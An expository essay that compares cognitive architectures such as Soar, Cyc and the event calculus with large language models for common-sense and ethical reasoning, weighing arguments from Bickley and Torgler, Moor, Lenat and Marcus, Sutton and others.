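# Cognitive architectures versus large-scale machine learning for common sense and ethical reasoning

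## What the claim says and what it compares

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that specifies the overall design of a mind, including which memories it has, how it gets from perception to action, and how it learns. Its designers settle that structure once, then add knowledge for each task or let the program learn some. Soar, one of the two oldest architectures still in wide use, dates from the early 1980s. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a neural network (a very large set of adjustable numbers arranged in layers). Nobody lays out its steps of thought, and it learns nearly everything it can do from training, mostly on text. Researchers have argued for decades over whether explicit design or learning from data is the better way to give machines common sense, meaning the everyday knowledge and inference that adults find too obvious to state.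 They now have the same argument about machines that reason about right and wrong.

Bickley and Torgler argue for cognitive architectures in a 2022 article in *AI and Society*. They call reliance on machine learning a "narrow brute force approach" and think it can backfire ethically. Their article combines at least five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

### The claims, taken separately

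The least controversial objection is that training data carry biases, which can lead a system to discriminate. This favors architectures only if the knowledge that designers write in by hand is less biased, which Bickley and Torgler do not argue. They make the more modest argument that designers who document how they build an architecture leave a record of the assumptions and biases they put in.

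They also hold that data on common sense are scarce, because people rarely write down what everyone can infer. If Jack picks up the TV remote in the lounge and walks into the kitchen, everyone knows the remote is now in the kitchen, though the story doesn't state it. One reply is that what people write about remotes and kitchens reflects what they take for granted, and that a network may be able to recover this knowledge from enough text. Only tests can settle whether it can. Scarcity is also a problem for cognitive architectures, which need to get the same unwritten knowledge from somewhere.

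Bickley and Torgler first make the claim about uncertain, incomplete and inconsistent information in a single sentence. Most of the technical support comes later, from the event calculus, a logic for reasoning about events and their effects. They note that this logic hardly appears in the mainstream literature on cognitive architectures.

They claim only that architectures can "help to move towards a better understanding" of how to model emotion, well-being and empathy. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Aaron Sloman in which different layers of a mind produce different emotions. Fright comes from a reactive layer, relief from a layer that deliberates, and love or anticipation from a layer that monitors the other two.

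Finally, they claim that architectures make decisions easier to explain. To build one, designers must decide how memory, goals and planning fit together, and an engineer can then trace a fault from the whole system to the module to the algorithm. A member of the public may only want to know how the facts about her led to the decision.

The article reports no experiment on any of this. Bickley and Torgler concede that existing architectures lack much of what makes us human, including common-sense interpretation of imprecise concepts, continual learning, emotion and motivation. Yet they recommend architectures for several of these same qualities, so their claim is best read as a prediction about what architectures could become.

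### One decision in Soar

The manual for Soar, a working cognitive architecture, uses a toy problem in which the program has to stack three blocks from a table into a tower, with A on B and B on C. Working memory, which holds the information Soar is currently processing, describes the scene in small pieces, such as "B1 is a block", "B1 has the name A" and "B1 is on the table". A separate memory holds the know-how as production rules, which are if-then rules that apply when their conditions match the contents of working memory.

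A cycle begins with input from the sensors. All rules whose conditions match then fire in parallel. Some rules only add detail, for example that a block with nothing on top of it is clear. Others propose operators, Soar's term for possible actions. Here they propose six, since each of the three blocks could go onto either of the other two. Further rules compare the proposals and record preferences, such as that one move is better than another or that a move should be rejected. Once no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. In the manual's example, the preferences allow a random choice. The rules for that operator then carry it out by changing the description of the scene or sending a command to a motor, and the cycle starts again.

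Soar automatically withdraws some inferences when their grounds no longer hold, which bears on the claim about changing information. When A lands on B, for example, the rule that marked B as clear no longer matches, so Soar withdraws that conclusion. The changes an operator makes, however, stay until something else changes them.

Suppose nobody has written rules for comparing the six moves. Soar cannot choose, and it reaches what Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*, calls an impasse. An impasse occurs when no rule proposes an operator, when the preferences are too few or too contradictory to pick a winner, or when no rule can immediately carry out the operator Soar has selected. Soar then opens a substate (older papers call it a subgoal), a scratch area where it can search its memories, try moves on an internal model or ask a person a question. With the blocks,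 it could simulate all six moves, find that moving B onto C leads towards the tower, and return a preference for that move. This ends the impasse, and Soar deletes the substate.

Soar keeps the solution, however. A mechanism called chunking works back through the reasoning in the substate, collects the facts of the original situation on which the result depended, and writes a new rule with those facts as its conditions and the result as its action. The next time those facts hold, the rule fires at once and there is no impasse. In *CogRec* (2025), a Soar agent queries a language model at an impasse and chunks the answer. Chunking is limited under uncertainty because it requires reasoning that always gives the same result. Soar therefore does not use it when it made the decision in the substate from numerical estimates of future reward.

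So Soar does have a general and rather elegant response to incomplete and conflicting knowledge. But the mechanism only prompts further reasoning, which draws on knowledge that must already be available. According to the manual, the architecture alone cannot solve any problem; someone has to add the procedural knowledge.

Laird rates Soar on fifteen capabilities in his own scorecard, giving eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no". Common-sense knowledge gets a "no", while emotion and language each get a "partial". He does not know whether Soar merely lacks the knowledge, which somebody could in principle supply, or whether its memories could not represent and retrieve that knowledge and its learning mechanisms could not acquire it. If only the knowledge is missing, the case for architectures still holds, but someone has to enter a very large amount of data. If the memories or learning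 mechanisms are at fault, the design itself needs to change. Laird also notes that researchers tend to take a few successful tasks as proof of a general capability, and that on a stricter view many items deserve no more than "partial".

### Other architectures, and a quarrel over labels

Soar is one of many cognitive architectures. In *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, Fan and Lan (2026) describe the mechanisms of ten, including the three that come up most often alongside Soar: ACT-R, CLARION and LIDA. ACT-R also runs on production rules, but its rules respond to the contents of small buffers, each for one type of information. How quickly it recalls a fact depends on the fact's activation, a number that rises with recent and frequent use. When several rules match, ACT-R uses learned utilities to choose between them. Researchers mostly use ACT-R to model human behaviour and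 Soar to build capable agents. Soar's design reflects this difference in that it puts no limit on the number of elements in working memory, as Laird notes in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022). CLARION has an explicit level of rules and an implicit level of learned tendencies, and each can train the other. In LIDA, many small processes form coalitions that compete for a limited workspace, and the winning coalition's content goes to memory and action processes throughout the system.

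Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, estimated that about three hundred architectures existed and surveyed 84, mostly ones with a working implementation, several peer-reviewed papers and some practical application. They sorted the architectures by how they represent knowledge. Symbolic architectures apply explicit rules to explicit symbols. They plan and reason well, but they handle perception and changing surroundings less well, and their initial knowledge base takes a lot of work to build. Connectionist architectures (called "emergent" in the survey) pass signals through networks of simple units, much like neural networks. They adapt and learn, but their knowledge is spread across the network and hard to read, and learning something new may damage what they learned before. Hybrid architectures, the largest group in the survey, combine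 the two.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Developers labeled only 34 of the 84 architectures themselves, and earlier surveys classify even Soar and ACT-R differently, some as symbolic and others as hybrid. Kotseruba and Tsotsos classify both as hybrid because each combines rules with numerical mechanisms such as activation values and learning from reward.

Bickley and Torgler count connectionist designs as cognitive architectures too, and a connectionist architecture is about as hard to read as any other neural network. Any advantage in explaining decisions must therefore come mainly from explicit symbols and rules, not just from being an architecture. A rule-based program can also show the rules behind its decisions without being a design for a whole mind.

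### How a large language model works

Training uses text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 when p = 0.5 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The procedure has no explicit rules about kitchens or remotes, but a network that somehow keeps track of where Jack has taken the remote will predict the rest of his story better than one that does not. This is the reason to expect training to produce some common sense, though how much it produces is an empirical question.

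A network at this stage continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, first on example answers and then on judgements about which of two answers is better. For current models, they add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, especially mathematics and code. The model writes a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and training makes the series that end in correct answers more likely.

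In ordinary use, the model's weights don't change. Everything specific to the task, such as the user's question or a retrieved document, goes in the context, the text the model uses to predict its next token. To use a tool, the model writes a request in an agreed format, ordinary software runs the search or calculation, and the result is added to the context. When a system also has lasting memory and a loop that keeps the model working towards a goal, developers call it a language agent.

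Such an agent begins to resemble a cognitive architecture with a neural network in the middle. Fan and Lan compare their ten older architectures with eight families of agent software and 42 more specialised systems. They conclude that language agents have reproduced much of the older machinery, often by inventing it independently. The control mechanisms have carried over less evenly. Fan and Lan did not find some combinations in the newer systems, including Soar's chain from a specific kind of impasse through an isolated substate to a stored solution. They also warn against matching systems by their labels, since an agent's "memory" may be an event log, a searchable store or just the current context. Their coding of the systems is provisional, and no independent coders checked it. They do not claim that the older mechanisms would perform better.

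In computing, "brute force" usually means trying every possibility, which a language model does not do when it answers a question. Soar's simulation of all six block moves is closer to that sense. The phrase fits language models better as a loose name for getting results from scale rather than from design. Training uses enormous quantities of text and computing power, and no developer decided how the network should represent a promise. But people design much of the later training and nearly all of the surrounding software. The label also leaves out the labour on the other side of the comparison, where someone must write the knowledge in, as the builders of the knowledge base Cyc set out to do by hand.

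The description of machine learning as "narrow" has held up less well. Bickley and Torgler had in mind its successes in chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and they cite one attempt at machine learning for common sense, from 2018, in a footnote. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left deep learning out of their survey because in 2016 it solved separate practical problems and offered no unified framework. A current language model handles tax questions, recipes and condolence letters with one set of weights. Critics can still doubt that it does so reliably, but reliability is a separate issue from narrowness.

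Comparing an architecture with a language model is therefore odd, because an architecture does nothing until it is given knowledge, and a language model already contains a great deal. Researchers can sensibly compare finished systems, but they still have to ask where a success came from. Kotseruba and Tsotsos give the example of Rosie, a Soar agent whose perceptual system for physical sensors is not part of Soar. Credit for what Rosie perceives belongs to the agent's builders. Similarly, a language agent's correct sum may come from its calculator.

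### Acting according to ethics and acting from it

For the ethical half of the claim, Bickley and Torgler rely on the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its fixed behaviour by its designers. Moor's examples in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) include cash machines that must pay out the right amount and aircraft alarms that warn of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically relevant facts in many kinds of situation and, when principles conflict, work out a resolution that suits the facts. Bickley and Torgler give the example of a self-driving car, whose collision avoidance is implicit ethics. The car would need explicit ethics to cross onto the wrong side of the road because doing so would save a pedestrian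 and endanger nobody else.

Moor's definition does not favour either side. He thought that a programmer might write in the ethical knowledge as explicit instructions, or that a neural network might acquire it through training. In a 2009 restatement, Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, he leaned slightly towards the programmer, but qualified this with "perhaps". He also allowed that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles, and that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree. On that generous reading, there is a fair case for counting a language model as explicit if it weighs a broken promise against an injury and gives its reasons. A stricter reading requires a system to represent the moral considerations and reason from them. Anyone can check this in a rule-based program by reading the rules, but it is much harder to establish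 for a language model, because the reasons it writes may not match the process that produced its decision.

That affects how to test such systems. Moor proposed comparing a robot's decisions with human judgements about what it should do, or asking the robot for its justifications and assessing those. He expected the justifications to be more convincing evidence. His preference looks doubtful today, because machines can now produce a fluent justification for almost any decision.

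He also connected common sense to ethical reasoning. Of the objections he considered, the lack of common sense was "probably the most serious", since a machine that does not understand a situation cannot judge what is right in it. Lack of empathy worried him less, because a robot might infer human needs from a theory of those needs and the behaviour that signals them, without feeling anything. This would be cognitive empathy (recognising another's emotion) rather than affective empathy (sharing it).

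### Kinds of evidence

These claims are different enough to need different evidence, but people on both sides often answer a question about reliability by proving that something is possible.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from principle | Why a design ought to help, or must fail, if the premises are true | That the premises are true of any actual system |
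| Formal demonstrations | That explicit rules give the right conclusion from missing or contradictory facts | That anyone can write such rules for everyday life at large |
| Working models | That a mechanism runs and behaves as intended in chosen cases | How it copes with cases its builders did not choose |
| Benchmarks | How often a system answers correctly across many questions | Why it does, or whether it met the questions in training |
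| Comparisons with people | How closely its answers match people's, or how people rate them | That the answers are right, or that the system feels anything |
| Stress tests | Whether success survives a change of wording, facts or sources | How often such changes turn up in practice |
| Combined systems | What one component adds, if the experimenters also run the system without it (an ablation) | How well either approach would do alone with the same effort |
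| Records of use | Costs, upkeep and failures over years | How a rival system would have done in the same job |

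## Arguments from principle

An argument from principle tries to establish what a kind of system can or cannot do without testing one. Both sides have offered many, and most of them conflate three questions. The first is whether a system can represent the right behaviour, meaning that some set of rules or weights would produce it. The second is whether the system can learn those rules or weights from a feasible amount of data and computing. The third is whether the finished system behaves correctly with any reliability. For example, some setting of a network's weights might multiply twenty-digit numbers without error, even if every real training run produces weights that succeed only nine times in ten.

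*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) sorts doubts about language models into five claims: that a task is uncomputable, that it is intractable (computable, but too slowly to be practical), that it is unlearnable, that the model cannot represent it, and that ascribing the ability to do it to such a system is a category error. None of the five is about reliability, which users will care about most.

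### Facts nobody writes down

Lenat, who founded the Cyc project, and Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, think that text leaves out the most basic common sense. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), they give the example of searching the web for whether people believe that cats can breathe. The search returns tens of millions of pages on related questions but none on that one, because nobody doubts it. If a system can learn from text only what the text contains, it will miss the basic facts that other knowledge depends on. When they asked ChatGPT in 2023 whether Vladimir Putin believes that cats can breathe, it gave a wrong answer.

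The argument is weak where it moves from "nobody states it" to "the text does not contain it", as Cyc's own method shows. To find facts worth adding, Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. From these two sentences, the staff recorded that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns don't have heads. They drew on their own knowledge to do this, but training also penalises a network that cannot distinguish words that go with horses from words that go with barns, and it does so over a vast number of such sentences.

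Some gaps remain. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, review a variation on a standard test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs. In the standard test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what she thinks is inside. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often answered as if she couldn't see the popcorn. Later researchers traced many errors on such altered stories to missing knowledge about the world, and many of the errors went away once the story spelled out what transparency implies. The argument is therefore a fair guide to where a text-trained system may have gaps, but it doesn't prove that such a system must lack common sense.

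### Causes and what would have happened

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges questions on a ladder with three rungs. Questions of association, on the lowest rung, concern how likely Y is when one sees X, written P(Y | X). Questions of intervention, on the second, concern how likely Y is when somebody makes X happen, written P(Y | do(X)). Counterfactual questions, on the top rung, concern whether Y would have happened if X had been different, given what did happen. Answers on one rung are generally not enough to answer questions on the rung above.

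Suppose a hall lamp and a porch lamp are always both on or both off, and each is on half the time. The hall lamp may control the porch lamp, or the porch lamp may control the hall lamp, and the records would be the same either way. If somebody forces the hall lamp on, the porch lamp is certain to come on under the first arrangement, but under the second it is still on with probability one half. An observer who has only these records, however many, cannot know which result to expect.

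Experiments also can't always show what would have happened to a particular person under a different treatment. Suppose that in a perfect trial, half the patients given a pill recover, and so do half of those not given it. The pill may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill without it and prevent everyone else from recovering. The trial results would be the same either way. If Anna took the pill and recovered, she would have recovered without it in the first case but not in the second. This matters for ethical reasoning because judgements of blame often depend on what would otherwise have happened.

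The mathematics is correct, but it counts against language models only if their training text is passive data, which is half true. The model does not intervene in anything while it learns to predict text, but the text is full of other people's interventions, such as clinical trials, repair manuals, and complaints that someone pressed the switch and nothing happened. It also includes explicit statements about what causes what. A language agent with tools can run its own experiments. A cognitive architecture that had only data from observing the lamps would have the same problem as a language model, unless a designer told it which lamp controls which. The ladder shows that any system needs causal assumptions or experiments, but it gives no reason to think that the assumptions have to be explicit symbols.

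### Thoughts with parts

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic case for symbols in 1988. Anyone who can think that Anna loves Ben can also think that Ben loves Anna, and people can keep forming new thoughts without any obvious limit. Building thoughts from reusable parts explains both abilities, since the same three parts make either thought about Anna and Ben. They argued that a neural network guarantees neither ability. For example, one could train it to handle "Anna loves Ben" but not "Ben loves Anna." They concluded that a network either fails to explain human thought or succeeds by implementing a system of structured symbols, in which case the explanation lies in the symbols.

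Engineers can accept the second outcome. Keller and Eisenmann report that researchers have found individual artificial neurons that respond to specific concepts, and circuits inside language models that support multi-step symbolic reasoning, although nothing in the design or training explicitly called for symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn could claim that this vindicates their theory of mind, but it does not help show that designers must put the symbols in. The remaining argument for doing so is reliability. A Soar rule with variables applies to any blocks that match its conditions, including blocks the system has never encountered. A trained network may recombine its concepts correctly in nearly every case and still fail on an unusual one, and nobody can tell from the weights which case that will be.

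Another supposed limit concerns how much a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can work out before it answers. A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Some problems need a series of steps that each depend on the one before, such as following a ball under cups as they are swapped. If there are enough swaps, the network has too few layers to follow them all, unless it has some shortcut for combining many swaps at once. The model can get around this limit by writing down where the ball is after each swap. That text becomes part of the context, so the next pass through the layers can start from the ball's latest position. A network with 100 layers that writes 50 intermediate tokens can do up to 5,000 layers of work in sequence.

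That answers only an objection about what the network can represent. Training may not find suitable weights even if they exist, and a model that has them can still make a mistake at one step and carry it into later ones. Keller and Eisenmann note, however, that models trained to write such steps perform better on various tasks involving logic and relational reasoning.

### Many ways of thinking

Marvin Minsky and Push Singh defended architectures on the grounds that common sense is too varied for any single method. *Computing commonsense* (Singh, Minsky and Eslick, 2004) gives the example of a simulated robot, Blue, that is trying to build a tower three blocks high but cannot reach the last block. Blue has to notice that its arm is at full stretch, give up on reaching, see that another robot, Pink, is closer, judge that helping would take Pink very little effort, and ask. This requires physical,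 bodily, spatial and social reasoning, and each works best with its own way of describing the scene.

They conclude that a machine needs many small, specialised processes, perhaps millions, with only some active at any time. "Critics" detect that the current way of thinking is failing, and "selectors" then switch on another. Links between descriptions keep the inactive processes up to date, so the machine does not have to start from scratch when it switches. In 2004 the implementation was still under way, and the paper reports no results.

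Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, give a further reason to care about overall design. They define common sense as the ability to make effective use of everyday knowledge in achieving practical goals, so no collection of facts has it, however large. They call a program that draws conclusions when a user presses a button a fancy calculator. A system with common sense, they argue, must also decide which knowledge to apply, when to apply it, and when to give up and think harder. They direct this criticism at Cyc as much as at machine learning.

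Both papers are persuasive about what common sense involves, but that doesn't mean engineers have to design the parts one by one. Singh and colleagues doubt that anything comparable to a human mind could reduce to a simple algorithm, but a simple training algorithm can produce an extremely complicated network that contains many methods. Brachman and Levesque leave open whether a system could learn some of the architecture or must have it from the start.

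### The sixteen requirements

Lenat and Marcus specified sixteen capabilities that a general AI should have if people are to trust it where errors have serious consequences. Six are forms of reasoning: deduction, induction, analogy, abduction (inference to the best explanation), defeasible reasoning (withdrawing a default conclusion when new facts contradict it), and weighing arguments for and against when a question has no single right answer. Two concern the logic of ordinary language. The system has to handle words like "every" and "some" correctly, so that it can tell from "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" that all Swedes share the king but not the mother. It also has to handle phrases such as "hopes that" and "believes that", even when one sits inside another.

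The system should keep track of the context in which a statement holds and of the limits of its own knowledge, and it should model what people know and care about. It should be able to explain any answer and cite the source of every fact it used. It should follow explicit ethical principles that everyone affected can inspect. It also needs broad and deep knowledge, and enough speed, command of language and physical skill for the job.

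They argue from this list that a trustworthy AI will have to combine language models with Cyc, because trust requires all sixteen, the language models of 2023 struggled with most of them, and Cyc has some engineering solution for each. But most of the sixteen describe what a system should do, not how it should do it. A learned system that did these things would meet those requirements, and the failures of 2023 don't show that later models must fail. Keller and Eisenmann note that in 2025 language models performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which takes a good deal of deduction.

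The argument for explicit reasoning succeeds for explanation and inspectable ethics if a system must show the reasoning that actually produced its answer. Lenat and Marcus ask for this, and Cyc can provide it because it prints the same steps it used to reach the answer. A language model's written reasons are not guaranteed to be the ones that produced its answer. There is a good case for demanding the actual reasoning when a decision affects someone's health or liberty, although, as Lenat and Marcus say, this is stricter than what people usually ask of each other.

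A readable argument can still be unreliable. Almost all of Cyc's rules hold only by default (for example, "people love their children"), and Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. If each step held 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all hundred would hold only about 37 per cent of the time.

### The Bitter Lesson and the cost of writing things down

The best-known argument for learning is historical. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds the same sequence repeated over seventy years of AI. Researchers build their own knowledge into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Eventually a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, which uses search and learning to exploit the falling cost of computing.

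Sutton argues from four cases. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In vision, neural networks displaced programs that looked for edges and other features that researchers had chosen. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that developers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

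Sutton and Minsky both start from the premise that minds contain an enormous number of different things. Minsky takes this as a reason to engineer a great many parts, while Sutton takes it as a reason not to try to engineer them.

The four past cases are evidence rather than proof, and they may not resemble ethics or common sense very closely. Chess and Go have winners, and a transcript of speech is right or wrong, so researchers can score a program's results and see whether more computing is helping. No such score exists for whether a lie was kind. Sutton's vision example also supports both sides, since he acknowledges that modern networks keep convolution, a design people put in by hand that makes the network look for the same pattern at every position in an image.

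Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is a stronger argument against systems like Cyc, where people write the contents, than against Soar. Soar's designers fixed a decision cycle and a way of learning from impasses, which are closer to the general methods that Sutton would allow. His last demand, for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", fits awkwardly with a language model trained on what people have already written.

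The labour of writing knowledge by hand is the more immediate problem. Cyc's tens of millions of assertions took about 2,000 person-years, and Lenat and Marcus admit that its knowledge is still often not deep or broad enough. General rules can reduce this labour a great deal, but somebody has to think of each one. For example, to record which of 10,000 common kinds of living thing are distinct from which others, Cyc would have needed on the order of a hundred million rules. Its staff instead gave it the Linnaean classification and one rule, that two groups are distinct unless one falls under the other.

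Lenat and Marcus suggest that language models could draft the assertions and Cyc could check them. When they tried this with GPT-3, a model from 2020, it mistranslated a question about touching a blue object in Paris into Cyc's language, making the date the thing that touched the object. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but if they make the plan work, the knowledge will have come from a learned system. The cost argument succeeds against writing all of common sense by hand, but it gives little reason to reject an architecture that gets its knowledge some other way.

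### Know-how and meaning

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from the 1960s onwards that no set of rules could capture everyday skill, however much effort went into writing them. A person crossing a crowded room doesn't consult rules. If she did, she would need more rules to tell her which ones applied, and then rules for applying those. Since the regress has to stop somewhere, Dreyfus concluded that skill must rest on something other than rules.

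Soar stops the regress with a fixed procedure in which rules fire when their conditions match, and no further rule has to authorise them. This answers the logical objection but not the practical one, that nobody can state the conditions for a great deal of what people know. Lenat and Marcus concede some of this when they allow that even English may be unable to express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener. Dreyfus seems to be right about skills of that kind, and learning from examples is the obvious alternative. His argument applies less to knowledge that people routinely put into words, such as the reasons for keeping a promise. It also gives little support to learning from text, because if no one can describe how to use a can opener, the training data won't contain a description either.

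The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990, also applies to both approaches. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary finds each unknown word defined only by other unknown words. A program whose symbols connect only to other symbols is in the same position, so perception and action must connect at least some of its symbols to the world. This is as true of Cyc's statement that horses have heads as it is of a language model that has learned about horses only from text.

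One answer to the lack of grounding is to connect systems to the world. Developers have connected Soar to robots with sensors, and Keller and Eisenmann point out that many of today's most powerful language models also process images, audio or video. How much such a connection matters probably depends on the task. A system can work out that a barn has no head from the relations between words alone, but it needs sound to judge whether a child in the next room is crying or laughing. Since both kinds of system can be given sensory input, grounding is not an argument for learning over explicit design.

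### What a logic can express and how fast it can infer

Defenders of explicit reasoning know well that the more a logic can express, the harder it is to work out what follows from what. Yet a program needs a very expressive logic to reason about some of the things people say. Lenat and Marcus give the example "Putin wants the U.S. to be worried that" China will blockade Taiwan once American tanks reach Ukraine, which describes a wish about a worry about a prediction.

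In propositional logic, each basic statement is either true or false, and there are no words like "every". A program can check an inference by trying all combinations of true and false, although thirty statements already have more than a billion. First-order logic adds "every" and "some", and no procedure can always tell whether a conclusion follows, because the search for a proof that does not exist may never end. Higher-order logic, which also allows statements about properties and other statements, is at least as hard to check. Most builders of symbolic systems therefore settle for a simpler logic that runs fast but cannot express much.

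Cyc keeps the expressive language but reasons with it in many ways instead of one. It stores the same knowledge in several forms and has more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, each fast at one kind of problem. One of them handles chains of location. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, Cyc looks up an answer that this reasoner stored in advance, instead of working up from city to state to country to planet. Cyc also had a general theorem prover as a last resort. The team switched it off around 2013, after noticing that more than a million queries in a row had used it and timed out. According to Lenat, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster.

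The trade-off is real, but it applies only to methods that must handle every possible case. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) makes a similar point about mathematics: finding proofs is provably hard as a general problem with infinitely many instances, yet programs have found proofs of individual results.

Language models also face this difficulty. They accept almost any sentence and respond at conversational speed, but they give up any guarantee that the response follows logically. Cyc instead gives up the guarantee of finding an answer, and it suspends work on a problem when it exceeds its time limit. A language model in the same position will usually produce an answer anyway. Which failure is worse depends on the use. For advice on a drug dose, most people would prefer no answer to one that may be wrong.

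### A proof that learning is intractable

The most ambitious argument against learning comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, who claim a mathematical proof that nobody can build human-like AI from data in a feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any method she likes. For each situation s there is a set B_s of behaviours that a person might show, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. She has to find a program A, no longer than some fixed size, for which

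Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the program's behaviour is human-like. The fraction on the right is the probability that a randomly chosen behaviour would be human-like. If 10 behaviours out of 1,000 are human-like, for example, it is 1 per cent. The program only has to beat that by a margin ε(n), where n is the length of a situation's description. The margin may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Dr. Ingenia does not have to succeed every time, but the same kind of limit applies to how fast her chance of success may shrink.

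The proof that Dr. Ingenia cannot meet even this very low standard works by contradiction, using a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives sample inputs with yes-or-no outputs and must decide whether a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that this problem is intractable. If a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's problem existed, one could run it many times on the samples and test the best resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and failure would indicate the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts its intractability, so the method cannot exist.

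Van Rooij and colleagues infer that existing systems are "decoys", which rigorous tests will always expose.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof errs in the samples it gives to Dr. Ingenia's method. The method has to work on records of human behaviour, but the proof gives it samples from any source that a computer can generate quickly, without showing that a method that works on the former would also work on the latter. Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, people's chess moves mostly obey the rules of chess. If the method must work on arbitrary sources, the theorem shows only that some functions are unlearnable, which has been well known since the 1980s.

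He supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, would prove that no machine can learn to classify those photographs. Machines learned to do so in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that it is intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint.

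Defenders might reply that human behaviour does include the hard cases, because people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results are as hard to predict as a secret code. Guerzhoy answers that the learning problem may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps written on the paper. If the data omit them, the problem may no longer be interesting, because people don't fault a learner for failing to predict messages encrypted with a key it has never seen.

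Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as published, but it does not establish that human cognition can be learned in a feasible time, and he acknowledges that no one has shown this. Even a repaired proof would do little to support cognitive architectures over machine learning, because it would apply to both. The proof allows Dr. Ingenia to produce her program by any means, not just machine learning, and the programs she may choose from can include logical circuits as well as neural networks.

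## Formal demonstrations with missing and contradictory facts

Defenders of explicit reasoning can also offer worked examples, a more modest kind of proof, in which a system reaches the right conclusion even though facts are missing or contradict each other. Some of the clearest examples come from the event calculus, the logic Bickley and Torgler rely on. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986, especially for databases.

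### Where the remote is

Shanahan, in *The Event Calculus Explained*, builds his version from events, points in time and fluents, which are facts that can change over time, such as which room Jack is in. Someone supplies a list of what happened and a description of what each kind of event does. Three axioms then settle which fluents hold when:

- HoldsAt(f, t) if f held at time 0 and not Clipped(0, f, t).
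- HoldsAt(f, t2) if Happens(e, t1), Initiates(e, f, t1), t1 is earlier than t2, and not Clipped(t1, f, t2).
- Clipped(t1, f, t2) if and only if some event between t1 and t2 terminates f.

A fact holds if it was true at the start or an event made it true, and nothing has made it false since. Researchers call this the commonsense law of inertia.

For the story about Jack, a programmer has to add some knowledge about carrying things:

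- Picking up the remote initiates Holding.
- Putting it down terminates Holding and initiates "the remote is in r", where r is the room Jack is in.
- Walking to the kitchen initiates "Jack is in the kitchen" and terminates "Jack is in the lounge".
- While Holding is true, the remote is in the same room as Jack.

Jack and the remote both start in the lounge. He picks it up at time 1 and walks to the kitchen at time 3. To find the remote at time 4, a program can reason as follows:

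1. The pick-up at time 1 initiated Holding, and no event between 1 and 4 terminated it. Jack is therefore still holding the remote at time 4.
2. The walk at time 3 initiated "Jack is in the kitchen", and nothing has terminated that either. Jack is therefore in the kitchen at time 4.
3. Since the remote is in the same room as Jack, it is in the kitchen.

If we add the fact that Jack put the remote down at time 2, an event between 1 and 4 terminates Holding, so step 1 fails, and therefore so does step 3. Step 2 still works, so Jack is still in the kitchen. Putting the remote down initiated "the remote is in the lounge", and nothing has moved it since, so the program now derives that it is in the lounge. A language model may well answer both versions correctly too, but we have no proof that it must.

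The first version of this example puts the remote in two rooms at once. The remote started in the lounge, and no event explicitly terminates "the remote is in the lounge", so by inertia it should still be there at time 4, but step 3 puts it in the kitchen. Shanahan's fuller version of the calculus has a predicate, Releases, which exempts a fluent from inertia after a certain event. To avoid the contradiction, the programmer has to add that picking up the remote releases its location.

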